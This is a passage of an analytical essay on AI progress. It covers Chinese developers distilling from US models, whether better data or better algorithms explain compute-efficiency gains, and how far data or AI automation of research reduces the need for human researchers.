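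In its paper on R1, however, DeepSeek says it pretrained the underlying model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include answers from OpenAI's models, although some of the web pages contained them. But this statement covers only pretraining, and distilled answers are most useful in later stages of training.

China rejected the accusations, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation that appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to the false accounts and hidden routes used to reach the models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

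Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it was attractive because developers could reuse the result of one expensive query many times. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

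An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The short Chinese lag discussed earlier left a factor of nearly seven that compute could not explain. Distillation would explain almost all of that if it saves a factor of six, but if it saves a factor of three, other causes must account for a further factor of slightly more than two. Epoch AI's "several-fold" is too vague to distinguish these cases, so either account could be right.

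### Reinforcement learning and access to a teacher

A student model still needs its own reinforcement learning. It learns from its own attempts during this stage, so another model's answers are a poor replacement. Lambert says producing these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A developer can start with examples from a rival, but it needs its own chips, practice tasks and engineers to continue.

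Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, and that a developer can start it without a teacher. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, a version of R1 that was given no examples of reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% and took about 101,000 chip-hours, while creating the examples for R1 and its students took about 5,000. So chips can replace the teacher, but a developer who has a teacher needs far fewer chips.

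Lambert wrote in August 2026 in *How distillation is used today* that distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance as developers do more reinforcement learning. He still expects it to help when a model enters a field where American developers are far ahead, such as advanced physics. But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so choosing and preparing the data is itself a research problem.

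Timing also limits what a student model can learn. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to have trained Kimi K3 on its outputs.

A company that owns a teacher model can make it harder for others to distill. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and the American agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A company can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers.

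Losing access to stronger models would probably delay Chinese developers and raise their costs, but not stop them. Millidge points out that Western developers buy similar data from human experts, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has such experts too, but a model's answers are much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have their own data.

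### Why students rarely overtake their teachers

None of R1's published students beat R1 on any of the mathematics, science or programming tests that DeepSeek reported for them. This includes a student based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which uses nearly twice as many parameters per token as R1 and scored 70.0% on AIME and 65.2% on GPQA.

A student model can sometimes do better than its teacher, because the developer trains it on only the teacher's best answers. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A student trained on the successful attempts learns from better answers than R1 usually produces. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus.

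But a leading company can use the same method on its own models, including ones it hasn't released, and can see the full probabilities behind each answer. Its rivals have to wait for a public release. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

Distillation can still help a follower indirectly, by leaving it more chips for its own experiments. DeepSeek's team calls distillation economical and effective, but thinks going beyond human intelligence may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Once a follower catches up with the stronger model, it needs its own chips and researchers to make further progress.

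## Has recent progress come more from better data or from better algorithms?

For small models evaluated on simple tests, better data has saved about three times as much compute as better algorithms. Nobody has published the same comparison for leading models. The largest measured gains from algorithms appear only at large scale, and extra compute explains most of the difference between the best models and the rest.

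### How analysts measure progress beyond compute

Models have improved faster than the growth in compute alone can explain. Analysts express the remaining improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. If reaching a given score took 10^24 operations one year and 10^23 the next, the multiplier is 10.

One way to estimate the multiplier is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute each year, and fit a line. Another is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date, then credit the effect of the date to better methods. Either way, the multiplier includes everything the compute estimates don't explain, so it combines the effects of better data and better model recipes with any errors in those estimates.

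In 2024 Anson Ho and others, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every eight months, and that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. They called this "algorithmic progress". The term suited their measure fairly well, since better training data does little to lower a model's loss on a fixed text. But people later applied the same rate to progress in general. Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress", which includes data quality, according to its *AI software progress*.

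Later estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a line for each of many performance levels. The 60× in the title is a weighted average across those lines.

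| Estimate | Compute multiplier per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study (loss) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (benchmarks), main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because few models have both a known amount of compute and comparable scores. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho's 2024 analysis also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting that assumption could reduce the estimated yearly gain to as little as a ninth.

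Even the table's mid-range estimates are hard to attribute to algorithms alone. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. But Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs aren't that different.

### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of this apparent algorithmic progress came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering. Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the questions in benchmark tests.

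Millidge thought outsiders had missed this because developers change everything at once. A model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would have been much worse than GPT-4, but OpenAI never released one, so people credited GPT-4's improvement to size or clever research. Millidge also pointed out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, mostly from large AI developers.

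That spending shows that developers value data, but they spend much more on compute, so we can't tell from spending which matters more. The Qwen3 example is limited too, because some of the gain comes from choosing data that suits the tests. Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure internet forums from 2008, for instance, which no benchmark measures.

Millidge made an exception for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, an algorithmic advance that had a massive effect but also depended on good data. To find out where the gains came from, Millidge proposed using a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe to train models on each year's data, with the same compute.

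### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a program selected from a far larger web crawl by predicting which ones would improve a model.

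They trained models with 10^17 to 10^19 operations, looking for the best model size at each compute budget, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or corpus needed to reach the same score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
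| Both | About 15 | 1.57 |

*The 15 is the yearly figure compounded over six years.*

Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, about three times the combined gain. The savings from better data and better recipes may partly overlap, so that a better recipe saves less once the data is good. Or recipes may save less in very small runs, and these runs are small, since a model with both improvements needs less than 10^18 operations to match the old one.

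The gain from data comes from its quality rather than its quantity, since a run of 10^19 operations at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 5.8 billion tokens, and even the 2019 corpus had about 9 billion. The experiment shows that developers can save a lot of compute by choosing better text, and anyone can download the corpora Patel and Han used. It doesn't support the idea that whoever holds the most data has the advantage.

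### What the 88% means

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at one budget. They fitted a formula that predicts each combination's score by adding a fixed number of points for its recipe and a fixed number for its corpus. The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. Interactions between data and recipes account for some of the remaining 12%, and so does noise, since they trained each combination only once.

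If the points from better data and a better recipe add up, a developer with an old recipe can match the score of a newer recipe by using better data. But better data doesn't make a better recipe less valuable, because the recipe adds the same number of points on any corpus. By the definitions used earlier, data and recipes would be neither substitutes nor complements in their effect on the score.

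The 88% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose seven recipes and seven corpora have strengths evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the score is the product of the two strengths. Recipes and corpora are then strong complements, since the best corpus is useless with the worst recipe, but an additive formula would still explain 82% of the variance. If the strengths ran from 1 to 2, improving the recipe would raise the score twice as much on the best corpus as on the worst, and an additive formula would explain 98%.

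The grid also can't tell us whether better data makes chips more or less valuable, because all 49 combinations had the same compute.

### Limits of the experiment

Patel and Han's largest runs used about 59,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study that similarly found that filtering helped when compute was small, but that no filtering was best with enough compute.

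The choice of benchmarks matters too. The Pile, a later corpus that includes scientific papers, code and court opinions, seemed to do much worse than the 2019 corpus. Patel and Han think most of that material doesn't help with simple questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order.

Most of the corpora are selections from the same web crawl, and selection can improve a fixed collection only so far. But the experiment leaves out new data, such as examples written by experts or generated by other models. Developers have relied on both in recent years, so the total contribution of data could be larger than the experiment suggests.

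The comparison may also understate the value of recipes. Patel and Han think the main achievement of recipe research was to make large training runs possible. Larger models tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research has gone into preventing this. A compute multiplier measured in small runs doesn't capture that benefit, because the old recipe still works at that size.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

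Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain found in Ho's 2024 study by keeping the data fixed and changing the algorithms. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other researchers' estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested.

They then compared two architectures across different amounts of compute. The LSTM, common before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The reducible loss falls as a power of compute for both, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer.

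The Transformer's advantage grows with scale because the exponents differ. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The compute multiplier is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase. The multiplier was about 8 for a Transformer trained with 10^15 operations and would be in the thousands at 10^22, based on the fitted curves.

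In the version of the paper revised in November 2026, the estimated gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold, which splits into three factors:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- The switch from Kaplan's split between model size and data to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7.
- All the other improvements together contribute 2.6.

The switches to the Transformer and to the Chinchilla split account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from many small improvements, few of which save even half the compute.

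The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates to 10^22 operations from experiments that stopped at around 10^17. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The factor of 3.7 depends on the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4, which raises the Transformer's share but leaves the total about the same.

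The remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 isn't an estimate of what data contributed. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality, and Ho's figure also came from loss, so neither number reflects much of better data's effect on a model's abilities.

The result also shows that measured progress can continue without new inventions. Suppose developers keep training ever larger Transformers of the same design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't improve relative to the previous year's Transformers. Some of the progress that analysts have credited to new algorithms therefore came from buying more chips.

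Forethought thinks the paper may understate this effect. The paper counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the advantage grew with compute.

### What small models show when the data is fixed

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studies a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contest keeps the data fixed, so better data can't explain the gains. Gundlach estimates that recipes for models of this kind improved by about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or almost 30-fold in total. That is much faster than Patel and Han's 1.24 times a year.

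Some of the contest's improvements work only at that size, so the figure is probably too high for recipes in general. But the public recipes Patel and Han used don't include every trick that contestants have found, so their figure may be too low.

Gundlach estimates that better data quality brought a gain of only 2 to 4 times over a similar period. OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-2 on about ten passes over its text, which wasted compute, and later developers saved some of that compute by using fresh text. Gundlach doubts that most progress comes from better data, but finds the idea more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics.

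*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives data a larger share. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which Q Labs used as its baseline, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms and 2.5 from more efficient software. These factors are guesses, and many other splits would also multiply to 600.

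### Compute, shared progress and company secrets

A February 2026 study asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" or simply use more compute. The researchers collected scores for 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions in MMLU. They converted each score to its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and fitted this formula:

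log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. It rose by 0.692 from start to end, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The developer effect measures what one company does better than others, and it varied between companies by the equivalent of up to a 61-fold difference in compute. Even models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold.

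Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the best score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3, while effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. Better methods helped smaller models much more, cutting the compute needed for a modest score by a factor of up to 8,000.

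The compute figures for large private models such as GPT-4.5 are rough outside estimates. When the researchers left those models out, compute was still the largest source of gains at the frontier. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the newest systems.

The study doesn't separate better data from better algorithms, because both are included in its period, developer and model effects. More text counts as more compute, since training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A company that trains the same model on ten times as many tokens is therefore counted as using ten times the compute, even if its advantage was having more data.

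It is also hard to tell whether a company's secret is better data or better methods. In a discussion of Byrnes's essay, a commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter thought DeepMind was ahead in its methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and a regression on compute and scores wouldn't show which.

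### Why the answers differ

| Study | Measure | Data | Largest runs (operations) | Largest source of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks | Varied | 10^19 | Better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | Fixed | About 10^17, extended to 10^22 | Two algorithmic changes that grow with scale |
| "Secret sauce" study | Exam questions | Not separated | About 10^27 | Compute |

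The choice between loss and benchmarks matters most when judging the effect of data. A model gets a low loss on a sample of web pages by predicting ordinary web pages well, including advertising and forum posts. A model trained on textbooks may do worse at that and still answer more questions correctly. Better data therefore looks unimportant when researchers measure loss, but very important when they test models on questions that resemble the training data.

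Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to that architecture, the largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach's team found. Their models were also too small to gain much from algorithms that help at large scale, and scale matters more for algorithms than for data. Gundlach's team, by contrast, kept the data fixed, so they couldn't detect any gain from better data.

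Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms have both mattered. It notes that models improved over the year before February 2026 though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than algorithms that need ever more compute.

The line between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, which are data, but those tasks were of little use for language models until researchers had a way to train models on them. When both are necessary, there is no single answer to which one caused more of the progress.

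### What this means for data, chips and ideas

If Patel and Han's results hold for larger models, a developer using 2019 data would need about 12 times as many chips as one using 2025 data. But this saving in chips came from selecting public text well, which takes people who know how to do it.

Gundlach's results imply that chips are more valuable. When an algorithm works better at large scale, developers with more compute gain more from the same published idea. They are also more likely to find such ideas. According to Forethought, the Kaplan and Chinchilla splits do about equally well at 10^20 operations, so a developer limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to notice the mistake in Kaplan's.

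A few research ideas seem to produce large advances, while many produce small ones. Some of the large advances also need more data. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations that Gundlach's team used, Kaplan's rule requires about 43 billion tokens, while a rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires about 210 billion. Gundlach's team counts the switch from Kaplan's rule to 20 tokens per parameter as an algorithmic improvement, but only developers with about five times as much text could take full advantage of it.

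## Does having more data reduce the need for researchers?

Data can make top researchers less necessary for a company applying a known method to a new product. There is little sign that it reduces the need for skilled people in general, because good data is largely their work. AI models, however, have started to reduce that need by doing part of the research, so a company can get more research done by buying chips.

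### Three kinds of expert

When people say that data can replace experts, they may be thinking of inventors, of engineers, or of the specialists who make the data.

Inventors come up with new methods, such as the Transformer. Lee's average engineer could do without inventors because deep learning was already public, not because data had replaced them. A company that needs a method nobody has published still needs inventors, and hiring many ordinary researchers may not help. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), who works at the research organisation GovAI, points out that standard economic models of research add up everyone's productivity. They therefore imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

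Engineers put known methods into practice. More data gives them more to do, because they have to remove duplicates, filter out poor text and test which sources help. A company with a huge collection and nobody who can sort it would miss most of the twelvefold saving described in the previous section.

The third group writes and checks training data. It includes mathematicians who solve problems step by step and programmers who set coding tasks and write the tests used to check the answers. Producing more of this data takes more hours of expert work.

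Developers spend a lot on such data, as the revenues of suppliers like Scale AI and Surge AI show, but outsiders don't know how much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing estimates of this spending minimal and suggests building better ones from suppliers' accounts. Those accounts would still leave out what developers spend on experts they employ directly.

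Creating a good task can take a lot of skilled labour, as test sets show. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. According to Tadepalli, METR has human completion times for 96 tasks, from timed attempts by professionals. Training tasks don't need to be timed, but someone still has to design them and find a reliable way to check the answers.

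Cunningham and colleagues think automation may eventually supply much of the data for the later stages of training, and that AI systems could help design the practice tasks. DeepSeek already generates many of its tasks automatically. Companies would then need fewer specialists because models running on chips would do their work, not because the companies had more data to begin with.

### What American researchers said they lacked

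*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from people in the United States who build or study AI systems. When asked what they would do first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled, about 52% of respondents said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Around a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

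Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of the project they considered most significant, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. The difference between data and people was not statistically significant.

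So these researchers, as a group, were short of both people and data. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that one makes up for the other, but it doesn't rule it out, because the researchers short of people may not have been the ones short of data. A better test would compare how much researchers with plenty of data and researchers with little would gain from an extra colleague.

The budget answers probably also understate spending on people. Collecting and cleaning data is mostly labour, so some of the fifth who chose data would be hiring too.

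Respondents ranked the factors differently when asked about the whole field instead of their own projects. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
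| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents wanted to hire people for their own projects but gave compute and data more credit for the field's progress. These views are compatible because a project can't start without someone who has the right skills, however much compute it has. The field already had many skilled people, so adding more may have made less difference than faster chips did.

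The sample limits what the survey can show about leading companies. Two thirds of those who completed it worked in academia. Fewer than 2% of the people on the team's list of about 31,000 email addresses answered, and those who did may not be typical. CSET also found that heavy users of compute were more worried about getting enough of it and more often put it first in their budgets, and the companies that train the largest models are the heaviest users. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Its budget figure of 52% combines researchers with programmers and engineers, so it doesn't show whether respondents lacked inventors or people to carry out known methods.

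### Progress with half the researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tried to measure the value of each input more directly. For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the group asked machine learning researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if one thing had been different. In one version, there were half as many researchers, with their quality unchanged. In another, half as much effort went into making training datasets larger and more available. In the hardware version, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The group repeated the questions for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

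| Change to the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 median | Progress lost, 2022 median |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| About half the fall in hardware costs | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

In both years, respondents thought that losing half the researchers would do the least damage. This is probably because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so half as many people would still have made more than half the discoveries. This would also explain why halving algorithmic progress causes a so much larger loss than halving the number of researchers.

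The losses from hardware, data and algorithms also give some evidence of whether these inputs can replace one another. If each contributed separately to progress, halving all three would halve progress, so the three separate losses would add up to 50%. If progress depended on their product, or on whichever was scarcest with the three in balance, halving any one of them would halve progress, and the losses would add up to 150%. The median losses add up to 140% in 2016 and 160% in 2022. Taken at face value, these totals suggest respondents thought that the benefit of each input depended on the others, so more data would not have made new algorithms less important.

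The medians may be unreliable. Different people answered different questions, so nobody had to make the numbers consistent, and respondents may have exaggerated the importance of whatever they were asked about. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 participants, though each answered only some of the questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that hardware costs again ranked as the most important input, while researcher effort and algorithms ranked as the least important. Respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. But many more of them than expected answered 0% or 100%, so the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% would mean, for example, that with half as many researchers the field would have made no progress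 in ten years.

Even careful respondents were guessing about a history that didn't happen. They were asked about decades that ended in 2016, 2022 and 2023, before models could do much research of their own.

Salary spending provides a rough check on the figure for researchers. A 2024 Epoch AI study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1%. With an elasticity of one third, halving the number of researchers would reduce research output by about 21% (1 − 0.5^(1/3)). That isn't far from the 25% to 30% in the surveys, although it is based on spending on individual models rather than progress in a whole field.

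### Researchers and compute at four companies

Besides survey answers, we can look at what companies buy to infer what they think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this approach to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the compute used for research. Their data contain 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, dated from 2014 to 2024.

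Their first model uses this formula, where σ is the elasticity:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, giving companies a reason to use more of it per employee. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company uses exactly ten times as much per employee, σ is 1. If it uses more than that, σ is above 1, and the company can easily replace researchers with compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

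The second model measures compute in experiments instead of operations. A method that works on a small AI model may fail on a large one, so researchers need to test their ideas at close to the size of the leading models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run at that scale. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

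The two models use the same records but lead to opposite conclusions. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the leading training runs become 1,000 times larger, and a company increases its research compute per employee 380-fold.

- **Counting operations.** The price falls tenfold and the company buys 380 times as much. The elasticity is ln 380 / ln 10, or about 2.6.
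- **Counting experiments.** Each experiment needs 1,000 times as many operations at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times more. Yet the number of experiments per employee falls only to 0.38 of what it was. The elasticity is ln(1/0.38) / ln 100, or about 0.2.

In the first case, the company seems eager to buy something that has become cheap. In the second, it keeps paying for something that has become very expensive, because its researchers can't work without it.

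The second description seems closer to how research on large models works, as the previous section's evidence on algorithms that help only at large scale also suggests. But the estimate based on it rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later Epoch AI estimate, again cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself bias the result if the true ratio stayed the same over time, but such a large disagreement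 makes it hard to trust that it did.

The staff numbers have a similar problem because they include sales and operations workers. Whitfill and Wu also note that four companies over a few years is a small sample, and that much of the variation in their data comes from the growth of training runs.

Data doesn't appear in either model. Adding it would require yearly figures for how much data each company bought or made and at what price, but even total spending is mostly unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to study researchers and compute: asking managers at AI companies to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The same three questions would work for researchers and data. If doubling both added more progress than the two separate gains combined, more data would make researchers more valuable.

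Public hiring figures don't suggest that data has made researchers dispensable. Epoch AI's figures, which Cunningham and colleagues also use, show total staff at leading companies growing two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. These companies had more data than almost anyone else and were buying more of it. But they were also buying more chips and selling more products, so they might have hired even faster with less data.

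### Chips that do research

By 2026 AI companies had a new source of research labour in AI models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to a company report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The same report compared people's and models' decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

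More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR gave estimates ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. Models also do much better at some kinds of research than at others. They generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run more efficiently, but often fail at complicated debugging.

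The importance of human researchers depends on how many kinds of work models can take over. Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that models can do and tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, since a good idea is of little use if nobody tests it. Tadepalli's main calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a hypothetical company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run models that do the work of another 9,000. Research capacity is how much work the company can do, measured in human researchers.

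| Share of tasks models can do | Research capacity | Loss if half the people leave | Gain from twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | None |
| Half | 4,200 | 44% | 12% |
| 80% | 9,200 | 21% | 58% |
| 95% | 10,000 | 5% | 90% |

A company's need for researchers depends on how many research tasks models can do, not on how much data the company has. While models can do only half the tasks, people are nearly as important as before. Doubling the chips adds little because the models already finish their part quickly, and people still have to do the rest. Once models can do almost everything, research capacity depends mainly on chips, and a company with few researchers could overtake one with many.

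Tadepalli expects the share of tasks that need people to shrink quickly. According to METR, the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of human working time across METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The calculation assumes that AI research resembles METR's tasks and that a task's length determines whether a model can do it. The second assumption may not hold, because a quick decision about which project to drop may be harder for a model than a week of programming.

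Tadepalli and Cunningham's team both ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips. If it could, progress would keep speeding up even at a company that stopped hiring. Tadepalli sets two conditions for this. Models must take over new tasks fast enough, and they must need ever less compute for the tasks they already do. Otherwise, a fixed number of chips would support only a fixed number of artificial researchers. Each condition has a score that must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability.

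Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If models have made researchers four times as productive since then, the gain is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold increase in productivity. By this estimate, AI companies still needed more people or chips to keep progress accelerating, although the team thinks the gain per point has been rising.

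Both models may exaggerate how far chips can replace people. Tadepalli counts the compute that runs the artificial researchers but not the compute their experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, most of a company's million artificial researchers could be waiting for compute to run their experiments. But that would be a shortage of chips rather than people, so headcount would still matter less.

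### What cheap research labour does to the value of data

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, human or artificial researchers improve the algorithms, which then combine with training compute and data to produce a more capable AI system. A company with plenty of research labour could therefore still lack the data to make full use of its discoveries, and cheap research labour might make data more valuable.

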